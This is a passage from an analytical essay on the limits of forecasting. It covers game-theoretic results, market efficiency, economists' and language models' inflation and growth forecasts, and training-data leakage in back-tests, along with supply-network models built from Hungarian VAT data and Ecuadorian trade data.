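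But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both moves are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose it is B who randomises, and that she expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. Writing u for the value she puts on each result, she needs

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake)

Once three of these values are fixed, only one exact value of the fourth works. Her expectation of 0.127 comes from her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten days only finitely many sequences of moves are possible, so her expectation can take only finitely many values. Her tastes could have been anywhere in a continuous range, and the chance that they exactly match one of those values is zero. The same is true of A. Therefore, on any given day at least one player is predicting badly.

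This argument, which Foster and Young credit to an earlier paper by James Jordan, covers players who care only about today's prize. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, with a much longer proof. Their theorem starts from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use all their moves some of the time. Small random amounts, drawn once before play begins, alter the payoffs, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from the moves they observe. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. In the version published in 2001, Foster and Young describe the predictions as substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time, a weaker claim than the draft's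 "in almost every time period".

The theorem restricts a superintelligence much less than its title suggests. It guarantees only that some player fails to predict, and that could always be the weaker player. The theorem also rules out information that an AI could have, such as B's tastes learned from her shopping records. Finally, the proof requires players to be exactly rational. If they tossed a coin whenever two moves were worth nearly the same to them, the argument from exact equality would no longer apply.

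Foster and Young say that the difficulty lies in the players' predictions of each other, and that an observer may still find regular averages. In games like this, if each player always makes the best reply to how often the other has chosen heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium ones. An AI that watched without playing could learn these frequencies. But an AI that played couldn't rely on keeping its predictions secret, because its moves would give the other player evidence about what it expects.

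A weaker player can also protect itself by tossing a coin to choose its move. The AI could then predict the next move correctly only half the time, however intelligent it was, although it could predict the odds perfectly. The theorem could matter more if both sides had equally capable AIs, as a manufacturer and its suppliers might when bargaining over prices.

### What trading does to a prediction

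In financial markets, traders who act on a forecast can remove the opportunity they had forecast. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices therefore cannot reveal everything traders could find out, as long as finding it out costs money. If they did, traders could get the information from prices for free, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would not reveal what it could uncover, and anyone who paid for it could make a large profit. The farmers in Brock and Hommes's model faced a similar choice between paying for a forecast and doing without one.

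The market can settle between these extremes, where research earns just enough to cover its cost. Suppose each informed trader gains £60,000 a year from research, minus £500 for every trader who does it. If the research costs £10,000, 100 traders will do it, because each then gains exactly £10,000. If AI cuts the cost to £1,000, 118 traders will do it, and prices will reflect more information. Some information will stay out of prices until research is free.

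A superintelligence might find patterns that no human trader has the resources to look for, but trading on them would weaken them. Say a metal costs £100 a tonne today, and the AI alone knows that it will cost £110 next month. If every thousand tonnes it buys raises today's price by £1, the price will reach £110 after it has bought 10,000 tonnes, and no predictable rise will remain. It will have paid an average of £105 a tonne, so it can make about £50,000 if it can sell later without lowering the price.

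If the AI kept its forecast secret and didn't trade, it could correctly predict a rise to £110 next month without contradicting Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, which is about how much traders can profit from information and how much of it prices will reveal. The argument applies to things people trade. Nobody can buy next year's unemployment rate cheaply today and sell it later, so a pattern in unemployment need not disappear when somebody discovers it, though a government that acts on the pattern may change it.

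The AI can't easily use such a forecast without revealing part of it. When it bought the metal, other traders saw the price rise to £110 and could infer that someone expected a shortage, even if they didn't know who was buying or why.

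## The record of economic forecasts, human and machine

If traders remove most predictable changes in a price, the best available forecast will often be that the price stays where it is. In a 1983 paper, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff used data from 1973 to 1981 to test how well the leading economic models of the time forecast the dollar's value against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, one to twelve months ahead. They even gave the models the actual later values of the money supplies, incomes and interest rates that were supposed to drive exchange rates, which no real forecaster could have known. The models still did no better overall than a forecast of no change.

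Economists have tried to overturn this result ever since. In 1995 Nelson Mark found that a model based on money and incomes beat the no-change forecast over three to four years, but Lutz Kilian and others later found that much of the advantage disappeared with more data and stricter tests. Barbara Rossi reviewed the field in 2013 and concluded that success depended on the choice of predictor, horizon, period and test. Charles Engel and Kenneth West had shown in 2005 that such models could be right and still fail to beat the no-change forecast. If a currency's value depends mainly on what traders expect far into the future, it will move almost entirely in response to news, even when money and incomes determine it. Poor exchange-rate forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast money or incomes.

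### How far ahead growth and inflation forecasts reach

Breitung and Knüppel found the two-quarter limit for growth using averages of many professional forecasters' predictions, collected by the survey firm Consensus Economics. The data cover the G7 countries and the euro area from 1996 to 2016, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead. The first of their two tests compares the forecasts' squared errors with the variance of growth, and the second checks whether forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. The median limit was 1.5 quarters by the first test and 2 by the second. Both tests gave only one quarter for Japan and Canada, while the second gave five for Italy. For changes in short-term interest rates, the median was two quarters.

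Inflation appeared predictable three quarters ahead, but these forecasts were of the price change over a whole year, which is roughly the sum of four quarterly changes. If quarterly changes were independent, a forecaster who knew one of the four and guessed the average for the rest would have 25% less squared error than one who guessed the average for all four. The survey takes place late in the quarter, when forecasters already know much of what has happened to prices, so even a forecast for three quarters ahead includes one partly known quarter. In the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of quarterly inflation are probably informative only for the current quarter.

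Advance notice of a tax change can let forecasters predict considerably further ahead without any greater skill on their part. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods in which Japan and the United Kingdom made large changes to value-added tax, because governments usually announce these well ahead. When they put the periods back, Japanese inflation became predictable at least six quarters ahead, as did household consumption in both countries.

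The tests can also miss weak predictability. Breitung and Knüppel simulated an economy in which current conditions still had a slight effect at least four quarters later. With 50 or 100 quarters of data, the tests detected the full horizon in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, and most often found a horizon of one quarter. The real samples had at most 79 quarters. Forecasters' skill therefore became too small to detect at two quarters, but some may have remained beyond that, though probably not enough to help a central bank much.

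### Recessions that forecasters missed

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined average private forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession and found 153 in 1,306 country-years. In April of the year before, the forecasts predicted a fall in output for only 5 of the 153. That number was 14 by October of that year, 84 by the following April, and 118 by October of the recession year. On average, the first forecasts overestimated growth by 5.85 percentage points and the last by 0.41.

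In April forecasts for the following year, forecasters predicted only eight recessions that did not happen. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than private forecasters, missing 147 of the 153 recessions at that stage. A separate count that includes very small economies, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found that the IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of slumps even by the spring of the downturn year.

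These counts may understate the forecasters' skill. Suppose growth will be −2 per cent in a recession and 3 per cent otherwise. A forecaster who sees a 30 per cent chance of recession should forecast 1.5 per cent, the average of the two weighted by their chances. The forecast would fall below zero only if the chance of recession exceeded 60 per cent, so a forecaster could recognize a serious risk of recession and still be counted as having missed it.

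An and colleagues also found that forecasters underestimated booms, which they took as a sign that forecasters may be reluctant to absorb news, good or bad. But even the best possible forecaster would underestimate booms and miss recessions, because forecasts always look too cautious when they are judged only against extreme outcomes. Someone who forecasts 3.5 for every throw of a die can't do better, yet the forecast is too low whenever the die shows a six.

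Forecasters' revisions are better evidence of reducible error. An and colleagues found that one downward revision tended to follow another. If a cut of 0.2 points in May is reliably followed by another in June, the forecaster could have made both cuts in May. An average of many forecasts may also move slowly because each forecaster notices different news, but pooling that news would remove the delay. In either case, a better forecaster could have made smaller errors using information that somebody already had. This would have helped less in April of the year before a recession, when forecasts for the countries heading into it were still close to those for ordinary years.

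### Machines at central banks

The Czech National Bank has run one of the few live comparisons between a machine and a central bank's own staff. Both estimated growth in the current quarter before the official figure appeared, a task called nowcasting. The bank's governor said in a speech, reported in EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), that the machine's average error since 2023 has been 0.22 percentage points and the economists' 0.21. Both had the same data on the same day, including weekly figures on electricity use and lorry traffic.

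The Czech model is a random forest, a method that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past quarters by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lorry traffic rose by more than 2 per cent, and forecasts the average growth in those with the same answers as the present quarter. The Czech model has 1,000 trees, each built from a random part of the data. Because it averages past outcomes, a standard random forest can't forecast growth higher or lower than any in its data, which is a serious weakness in a crisis.

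The governor predicted that the machine would soon be better than the economists. A difference of 0.01 points over about fifteen quarters can't show which is better today. The economists also combined all the bank's models with their own judgement, so the machine's forecasts may have influenced theirs.

Other tests of random forests used past data. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compared methods on Dutch output from 1992 to 2018 and found the random forest the most accurate on average for forecasts and nowcasts, though an older statistical method did best at estimating the quarter that had just ended. Gawthorpe's *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* found that a forest beat the Czech finance ministry and central bank one step ahead but only matched them over the next four quarters. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha,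 Botka and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forest which estimates the whole range of possible outcomes improved on standard linear models. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) describes the European Central Bank's machine-learning models as still experimental and a complement to its established ones.

Language models can forecast without any special training, because a user only has to ask. In the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, researchers asked OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 for Czech inflation one year ahead, as if from each quarter since the start of 2019. They compared the answers with the forecasts of market analysts and of the bank's core model. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

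| Period | OpenAI o1 | Grok 2 | Market analysts | Bank's core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters, 2020–2024 | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |
| Stable inflation, to early 2021 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation, to early 2023 | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
| Return to target, to late 2024 | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |

The overall ranking depends almost entirely on the eight quarters of high inflation. They account for about 95 per cent of o1's total squared error and 99 per cent of the core model's. o1 came first because its forecasts were slightly less wrong in that period, although the core model was more accurate in the other two.

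An adviser to the governor offered an explanation in the Czech article *Velký experiment v ČNB. Michl poslal na inflaci umělou inteligenci*, published by e15. He said economic models tend to pull inflation quickly back to its long-run average, while language models do not. That would help o1's forecasts while prices were surging and hurt them afterwards, as the table shows. But o1 had also learned from text written after most of the forecast dates, which gave it an advantage over the analysts.

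### When the answers are in the training data

Forecasters often back-test a method by giving it the data available at some earlier date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. The test is fair only if the method contains no knowledge from after that date. A language model trained in 2023 has learned from thousands of articles about the inflation of 2022. The Czech researchers told the models to assume that they had no access to later information, but this instruction couldn't remove what the models had already learned.

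A model can gain from this without remembering an exact figure. If inflation is usually 2 per cent but jumps to 12, a forecaster who hasn't seen the outcome and expects 2 per cent misses by 10 points. A model that vaguely associates the year with rising prices might forecast 7 per cent and miss by only 5, which cuts its squared error by three quarters without any foresight. o1's large errors show that it wasn't just repeating published figures, but a partial leak could easily produce its narrow lead over the core model. The same doubt applies to a study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, cited by the Czech researchers, in which Google's PaLM model beat professional inflation forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023.

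One remedy is to score a model only on events after its training data end. Alam and colleagues, including an economist at the San Francisco Fed, did this in a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast. *AI can't even forecast inflation*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, describes the results for three periods. Up to April 2023, when the models had certainly seen the outcomes, ChatGPT's error was more than twice the Cleveland Fed's. From May 2023 to April 2024, when the researchers could not be sure what the models had seen, it was more than 12 times as large. After April 2024, the only period that was clearly after the training data ended, it was more than seven times as large.

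Relative to the Cleveland Fed, ChatGPT did best when its training data could have included the answers. Leaked knowledge would produce this pattern, but the ratios are weak evidence of it because the Cleveland Fed's error was tiny in the calm last period, so even a modest error by ChatGPT would have produced a large ratio. The newsletter's conclusion that ChatGPT is "absolutely useless for economics" goes much too far. The study compared general-purpose models whose training ended in 2023 or 2024 with a tool built for a single task, and newer models may do better.

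Testing a model only on events after its training data ends leaves few observations, often no more than a year or two of monthly figures. Researchers can instead train a separate model on text that stops at each forecast date, but such models are expensive to build and usually much smaller than the leading ones. They can also hide names and dates from a model, though it may still recognise a famous episode from the numbers. The cleanest method is to record forecasts before the outcome exists, as the Czech National Bank has done with its nowcasts since 2023, but it is also the slowest because each country produces only four growth figures a year.

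Training on later events can bias a language model even when it is used only to read text. CryptoRank's *ECB uses ChatGPT to boost GDP accuracy* quotes a European Central Bank paper in which ChatGPT scored the written commentary of a business survey, and adding the scores made growth nowcasts significantly more accurate. If the model's training data covers a recession that followed a survey, it may score that survey's commentary as gloomier than a reader would have at the time.

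Later knowledge can also leak into tests of older methods. A test on revised statistics gives the forecaster data that nobody had at the time. *Forecasting Czech GDP using mixed frequency data models* avoids this by using the figures as first published. Researchers also choose which methods to test after seeing which ones have worked. Even a time-series model trained on no text may have been trained on the series it is later asked to forecast.

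### What a tie between forecasters means

The Czech economists and the random forest work in very different ways and have almost equal errors, but this doesn't show that both are close to the error floor. For any given body of data, only one forecast has the lowest expected squared error. If two forecasters with the same data regularly give different forecasts, at least one of them must have an expected error above that minimum, even if their records are identical.

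The size of the disagreement between two forecasters shows how much they could gain by combining their forecasts. The squared error of the average of two forecasts equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. If each forecaster has a mean squared error of 100 and the mean squared difference between their forecasts is 64, the average has a mean squared error of 100 − 64/4 = 84. The lowest achievable error can therefore be no higher than 84. When researchers combined the Czech central bank's earlier nowcasts with those of a statistical model, the errors fell on average.

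If the two forecasters almost always agree, averaging their forecasts gains almost nothing, and the tie is harder to interpret. Both may be close to the best forecast their shared data allow, or both may be making the same mistake. The IMF and private forecasters agree closely, but they read the same statistics and can see each other's forecasts, so their agreement is little more evidence than either forecast alone. The Prague comparison deliberately gave both sides the same data, so even if both had used those data perfectly, a forecaster with better data might still beat them.

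Forecasters can also be expected to tie when they predict far ahead. Between 2005 and 2014, the Czech National Bank's growth forecasts beat the statistical models in *Forecasting Czech GDP using mixed frequency data models* at short horizons, but some of those models matched or slightly beat the bank at longer ones. Every sensible method moves towards the long-run average as the horizon lengthens and there is less information to use. The American inflation forecasts that Breitung and Knüppel plotted for 2016 all settled at about 2.3 per cent at longer horizons, almost exactly the average of the period. Forecasters who all give the average will make the same errors, whether or not someone with more information could do better.

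The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 is stronger evidence of a high floor on forecast error, because analysts, an economic model and two language models all missed it by 8 to 10 percentage points, even though the language models may have been trained on data from after the forecast date. But part of the surge followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which American officials had warned about since November 2021. By the end of 2021, a forecaster who took those warnings seriously and worked out how an invasion would affect gas prices could have given a higher probability of high inflation. The warnings came too late to help with a forecast made a year before the invasion.

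## Studies that give the forecaster far more data

The forecasters in these comparisons worked mostly from published statistics, so a shortage of data could explain many of their errors. Other researchers have tested how much forecasts improve with far more data, such as thousands of facts about each family in a survey, hundreds of millions of messages on a social network, or a record of almost every sale between a country's firms.

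### Thousands of facts about each family

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand American children since their births around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran a prediction contest on its data. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's job loss and job training. The organisers showed the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions for others whose outcomes they had withheld.

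The score was R², the share by which a model reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average. If predicting the average grade for everyone gives a mean squared error of 100 and a model's is 80, the model's R² is 0.2. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from always predicting the average.

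A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Sunstein describes the teams as only slightly better than chance, which fits four of the outcomes but is too harsh for grades and hardship.

Salganik and colleagues found that the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so averaging them could improve accuracy only slightly. Better analysis of the same survey answers would therefore probably not have helped much. The causes that Lundberg and colleagues later found in interviews, such as Charles's term at online school, were not in the survey data.

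But the contest gave the teams many facts about few families, with about six times as many variables as families whose answers they could learn from. Suppose 10,000 of those variables have nothing to do with grades. About 100 of them will still pass a statistical test that one in a hundred passes by chance, so a careful method has to ignore weak signals, including real ones. With data on millions of families, it could tell real signals from chance ones. Salganik and colleagues therefore claim only that there are practical limits in some settings. Economists who forecast national output have the same problem, because a statistical office can start collecting thousands of new series but can't add more quarters to the past.

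### Hundreds of millions of posts

Before building their artificial network, Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would share real posts on Twitter. They collected 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

Facts about a post's content, such as its topic and the past popularity of the link, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as their number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had shared the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of posts with complete data. Everything else the researchers tried added almost nothing. The best earlier study had reached about 0.34.

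Because one crude measure did nearly as well as all the others together, Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is chance. This inference is weak. A new variable adds nothing if it duplicates information in the user's record, but a different kind of fact, such as whether a celebrity is about to share the post, might add a lot. The researchers admit they can't rule this out, which is why they turned to simulation.

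Their artificial network had 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings. One user posts something, and each follower passes it on with a fixed probability. The followers of those who passed it on may then do the same, until a round comes in which nobody does. The researchers chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and ran each combination 1,000 times, which made 8 billion simulations. The runs of one combination differ only by chance, so the best possible R² is

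R² = 1 − (average variance among repeated runs) / (variance among all runs)

If the first variance is 40 and the second is 100, even a predictor who knows the user and the post's infectiousness exactly can't score above 0.6.

This method produced the figures of 93 per cent for equally infectious posts and 60 per cent for posts that varied. Variety lowers the figure because chance matters most for the most infectious posts. In a simple version, a post starts with one person. If each person who shares it sets off 0.5 further shares on average, it reaches 2 people on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If each sets off 0.9, it reaches 10 people on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A few such posts can account for most of the variance, and knowing exactly how infectious they are does little to help predict their reach. Errors in estimating infectiousness reduce accuracy further.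 In one set of simulations, the best possible R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

In the simulation, whether each follower shares the post is determined by a random draw. A real follower's decision depends on whether she is awake, likes the subject and has already seen the post, so a predictor who knew these things would face less uncertainty. The 60 per cent is therefore a limit for someone who knows the post and its author but nothing about the state of the audience. Anyone who simulates an economy to find its error floor also has to choose what to leave to chance, and the floor they find will depend on that choice.

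### Which firm sells to which

The contest and the Twitter study mostly treated each family or post separately. Data on how the parts of an economy are connected could be more useful, because the failure of one firm may harm the firms that trade with it. A production network maps which firms supply which others. Economists have usually had to work with input–output tables, which give only the total sales between each pair of industries. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Firm-level production networks* that the most detailed American tables have 405 industries, while the country has about six million firms.

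*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show what a table by industry leaves out. The paper identifies the firms by number, and the trades used here are invented to make the example easier to follow. Three mills sell wire to two spring makers. Mill A sells one unit to the first, mill C sells one unit to the second, and mill B sells one unit to each. The first spring maker sells only to carmakers, who get half of their inputs from it. The second sells only to mattress makers, who get two thirds of theirs from it.

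If mill A fails, the first spring maker loses half of its wire and makes half as many springs. The carmakers then lose a quarter of their inputs and output, and the mattress makers lose nothing. If mill C fails instead, the mattress makers lose a third of their output and the carmakers lose nothing. In a table by industry, the two failures look identical because each cuts wire output by 25 per cent. The table implies that spring output also falls by 25 per cent and that both groups of customers lose output.

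| | Carmakers' loss | Mattress makers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mill A fails | 25% | 0% |
| Mill C fails | 0% | 33% |
| Estimate by industry, for either failure | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The estimate by industry is exactly the average of the two real outcomes, so it is the best forecast for someone who knows only that one of these two mills has failed and that each is equally likely to be the one. No amount of intelligence could improve on it without more information, but anyone who had the map and knew which mill had failed could work out the right answer by hand.

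### The Hungarian comparison

To find out how much this matters in a real economy, Diem and colleagues used Hungarian value-added tax (VAT) records for 2019, covering 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 links between suppliers and customers. Firms in the same industry differed greatly in what they bought and where they sold. If one firm buys half its inputs from steelmakers and half from chemical firms, and another buys only from steelmakers, their purchases overlap by 50 per cent. The average overlap between two Hungarian firms in the same industry was only about a fifth, for both purchases and sales. It was higher among firms with more than 35 trading partners, but still only about a third for purchases.

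The researchers then simulated the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They measured the initial shock to each firm by how much its number of employees fell between January and May 2020, so a firm that had kept 80 per cent of its staff could produce at most 80 per cent of its usual output. Losses then spread to both customers and suppliers. A firm that ran short of an essential input had to cut its output in proportion, even if it had plenty of everything else, while a shortage of other inputs reduced output less. A firm whose customers cut production lost sales according to how much it normally sold them.

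On the map of firms, the simulated economy lost 11.5 per cent of its output. When the researchers merged the firms into 86 industries and ran the same shock, it lost 9.6 per cent, about a sixth less. They also created 1,000 alternative shocks that hit different firms within each industry but did the same total damage to it. The industry-level estimate stayed at 9.6 per cent, but the loss on the map ranged from 10.5 to 15.3 per cent. The industry-level estimate was too low by 18.7 per cent on average and by 37.1 per cent for the most extreme of these invented shocks, which is the source of the much-quoted figure of 37 per cent.

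In the example of the mills, the errors of the industry estimate average out, but in Hungary the estimate was too low every time. One reason is that a firm needs both workers and supplies. Suppose an industry has two equal firms, and one loses half its workers while the other loses half its supplies. Each can produce only half as much as before, so the industry's output falls by 50 per cent. But the industry as a whole still has 75 per cent of its workers and of its supplies, so someone who looks only at these totals will expect a fall of 25 per cent.

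The errors for single industries were larger, averaging about 30 per cent across industries. The estimate for makers of computers and electronics was about 60 per cent too low on average, and the one for services that support finance and insurance was 150 per cent too high.

The comparison is between simulations from two versions of one model, so the gap between them is a forecasting error only if the version with firms is right. *VAT data could help countries prepare better for crises*, a news article from the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where most of the researchers work, says that the results for firms were much closer to the actual recession. Hungary's gross domestic product fell by 14.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, which is closer to the 11.5 per cent from the version with firms than to the 9.6 per cent from the other version.

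But this is weak support for the model. The 11.5 per cent is a loss of sales between firms, not a fall in gross domestic product. When Diem and colleagues put the same shock through a standard economic model that estimates gross domestic product, it fell by 7.1 per cent at the level of firms and 5.5 per cent at the level of industries, half the actual fall or less. The simulation may also count some damage twice. If a firm dismissed staff in April after its customers stopped ordering, the employment figures already reflect those lost orders, and the simulation adds their effect again. Diem and colleagues also had no data on imports or exports.

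The assumption about essential inputs affects the estimated losses at least as much as the detail of the map does. When the researchers assumed that firms could freely replace any missing input with others, the industry-level estimate fell from 9.6 to 5.5 per cent, a bigger change than merging the firms had made. The losses estimated from the map fell to between 9.5 and 10.8 per cent. Studies of natural disasters suggest that real firms struggle to replace lost inputs in the short run. One study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan estimated that disrupted supply chains reduced national growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

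A forecaster using the map would also have to know which firms a shock was going to hit. Diem and colleagues took this from employment records that did not exist until after the damage. In January 2020, a forecaster could not have learned from the map alone that a pandemic was about to close restaurants.

### Forecasts tested against real events

In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues used a model of a production network to predict that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was later 22.1 per cent. The median of the other forecasts they compared with theirs was about 17 per cent, and the Bank of England had expected a fall of about 30 per cent.

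Their model simulated several dozen industries day by day through the lockdown. It estimated how many people in each industry could still work and how far consumers would cut their spending, and it let firms run down their stocks before shortages stopped production. A survey of industry analysts identified the inputs each industry couldn't do without. A steelworks, for example, can't run without iron but can manage for months without management consultants.

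This is better evidence than comparing one simulation with another, because the researchers published their forecast before anyone knew the actual figure. But it is one number for one quarter, which was already half over. The government had announced which businesses had to close, so the forecasters had to work out the consequences of a known shock. A good result on that task is little evidence that they could have foreseen the shock.

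The success also weakens the claim that forecasting requires data on firms, since Pichler and colleagues used data on industries. If their estimate had been too low by 18.7 per cent, the Hungarian average, they would have predicted a fall of about 18 per cent when the true fall was 22.1 per cent. Either merging firms into industries caused a smaller error in Britain, or another assumption happened to offset the error. Diem and colleagues acknowledge that models of industries have forecast well, and that a model of firms is much harder to set up because it requires estimates of how a shock affects hundreds of thousands of firms instead of a few dozen industries.

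In a more ambitious test from Austria, published in 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues, including Cars Hommes, who had studied chaotic farm prices, described an agent-based model, which simulates individual households and firms that follow set rules. The researchers matched the model's millions of households and firms to census data, business registers, national accounts and input–output tables. They then compared its forecasts of growth, inflation and other economy-wide measures with those of two standard tools: a vector autoregression, which predicts a few series from their own recent values, and a model of the kind that central banks use.

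The simulation could compete with both. The researchers present this as a breakthrough, since no agent-based model had managed it before. But the result is rather discouraging about how much error more data can remove. A simulation of a whole national economy, built from nearly all of a statistical office's sources, forecast the totals about as well as a handful of equations fitted to a few series. The rules that its households and firms follow are the modellers' simplifications, so better rules might get more out of the same data. Because of its detail, the simulation clearly can be used to answer questions that the small models can't, such as how a lockdown would affect hotels as opposed to builders.

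### Rebuilding a map from partial data

Few forecasters have data on which firms supply which others. According to the Complexity Science Hub, more than 160 countries levy VAT, but only about a dozen record it in a way that reveals who supplies whom. Germany and Austria could do so with a small change to the forms firms fill in. Bacilieri and colleagues list studies based on such tax records from 17 countries. Commercial databases cover mostly large firms.

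Even good records leave out many supply links. In Ecuador and in recent Hungarian data, where firms must report every sale however small, Bacilieri and colleagues found that firms have about 40 suppliers on average. The Hungarian map for 2019 has only about 4.5 per firm, because the tax office did not yet collect the smallest transactions and Diem and colleagues removed one-off purchases. The missing links carry little money, but a factory may be unable to run without a seal that costs a few euros.

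Fessina, Cimini and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk*, tested whether researchers can reconstruct a supply chain network without seeing it. They kept only the larger transactions in Ecuador's real 2008 network, which left 29,089 firms and 130,044 links, and tried to reproduce this network from summary figures.

Their methods assign trade in proportion to size. Suppose an industry sells 1,000 in total, one foundry in it sells 100, and a carmaker buys 50 from the industry. The foundry's proportional share of that 50 is 5. But real firms buy from only a few suppliers, so the method might give this pair a 20 per cent chance of trading and a sale of 25 if they do, which is still 5 on average. Bigger firms get a higher chance of a link, and the researchers scale the chances so that the expected number of links is right. They drew 1,000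 possible networks in this way.

To test the rebuilt maps, the researchers simulated each firm's failure on them and on the real map, then compared how much of the economy's output it would destroy.

| What the method used | Correlation with the real map |
|---|---|
| Each firm's sales and its purchases from each industry, plus the number of links | about 0.8 |
| Each firm's total sales and purchases, trade between industries, and the number of links | about 0.8 |
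| Each firm's total sales and purchases, plus the number of links | about 0.7 |
| Each firm's sales and its purchases from each industry, without the number of links | about 0.4 |

The fourth method did badly because it connects a supplier to every firm that buys from its industry, so a small maker of an essential part appears able to stop the whole economy. The second result is the most useful because most countries publish figures for trade between industries. To apply it, the researchers assumed that each firm divides its spending among industries in the same proportions as its own industry does. But they still took the number of links from the real map, and in a country without a map, someone would have to guess that number.

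The two best methods each found 7 of the 10 firms whose failure would do the most damage, and 9 of the top 15. Fessina and colleagues found that the most detailed method missed six of the smaller firms in the true top 15 and listed six much bigger ones instead. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about small firms in important positions, because the method assigns links by size and can't find firms that are important for unrelated reasons.

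The risks on the real map are also simulated, so the test shows how well a rebuilt map can replace the real one in this model, but not whether the model is right. In the simulation, the failure of Ecuador's riskiest firms could destroy 40 to 50 per cent of national output. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that customers can't replace an essential supplier. With a simpler measure of risk, in which losses spread in proportion and no input is essential, even the fourth method had a correlation of 0.93. If shocks spread that way, forecasters would need to know little more than each firm's size and what it buys.

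A rebuilt map can also leave particular links uncertain. For example, it can give a 20 per cent chance that a particular foundry supplies a carmaker, while the carmaker's purchasing manager could find out by checking the accounts.

### What a map can predict, and for how long

Better data have so far helped most with conditional forecasts about specific firms. If a forecaster knows that mill A has closed, a map of supply links shows which customers will run short of wire. The map helps much less with forecasting next year's growth, and it can't show whether mill A will close, which may depend on private information such as the owner's savings.

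Effects on suppliers should be the easiest to trace, because in the Hungarian model they shrink in proportion at each step. Suppose a manufacturer that buys 40 per cent of a parts maker's output stops ordering. The parts maker cuts its own purchases by 40 per cent. A foundry that sells half its output to the parts maker then loses 20 per cent of its sales, and a sand merchant that sells a tenth of its output to the foundry loses 2 per cent. A purchasing board with such a map could use this calculation to check an AI's claim that dropping a supplier will hardly affect firms elsewhere. Bacilieri and colleagues also found that some firms have a very large number of customers but none has a similarly large number of suppliers, so there will usually be fairly few suppliers to check at each step.

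Effects on customers are harder to predict because they do not necessarily shrink. If the parts maker itself closes and nobody else makes its part, the manufacturer may have to stop production altogether. Whether the part is essential then matters more than what it costs. To judge which inputs are essential, Diem and colleagues used the same survey of analysts as Pichler and colleagues, which rates inputs for 56 broad industries rather than for individual firms. An AI that read product manuals and engineering drawings could probably do much better.

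How long a map remains accurate depends on how often firms change suppliers. Diem and colleagues started with about two million Hungarian links and kept only those with sales in at least two quarters. This removed nearly half of the links but only about a tenth of the value traded. Many trading relationships are therefore brief, but most of the money flows through ones that last at least several months. The researchers also found that a firm's mix of purchases stays fairly similar from year to year. Its suppliers may still change, since a firm can spend the same share of its budget on steel every year and still switch steelmakers.

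If firms moved a tenth of their trade to new partners each quarter, a map would still describe about 66 per cent of trade after one year and 28 per cent after three. A tax office could prevent most of this decay by updating the map every month. But a shock also changes the map, because when a supplier fails, its customers look for another one, and the rival that takes over the orders gains. The Hungarian model has only a rough rule for this, and its steps don't correspond to days or weeks, so it can estimate how large the losses will be but not when they will occur.

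When a supplier closes, its customers lose output only from the time their stocks run out until they find a replacement. A factory that gets half its wire from mill A and has six weeks' worth in its warehouse can cover the missing half for twelve weeks. If it finds a new mill in that time, it will lose no output, even though the map shows it losing half. If the search takes sixteen weeks, it will run at half its usual rate for the last four. VAT records include neither the stocks nor the time needed to find a new supplier, so a forecaster would have to get both from the factory.

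## Live forecasting contests between AI systems and people

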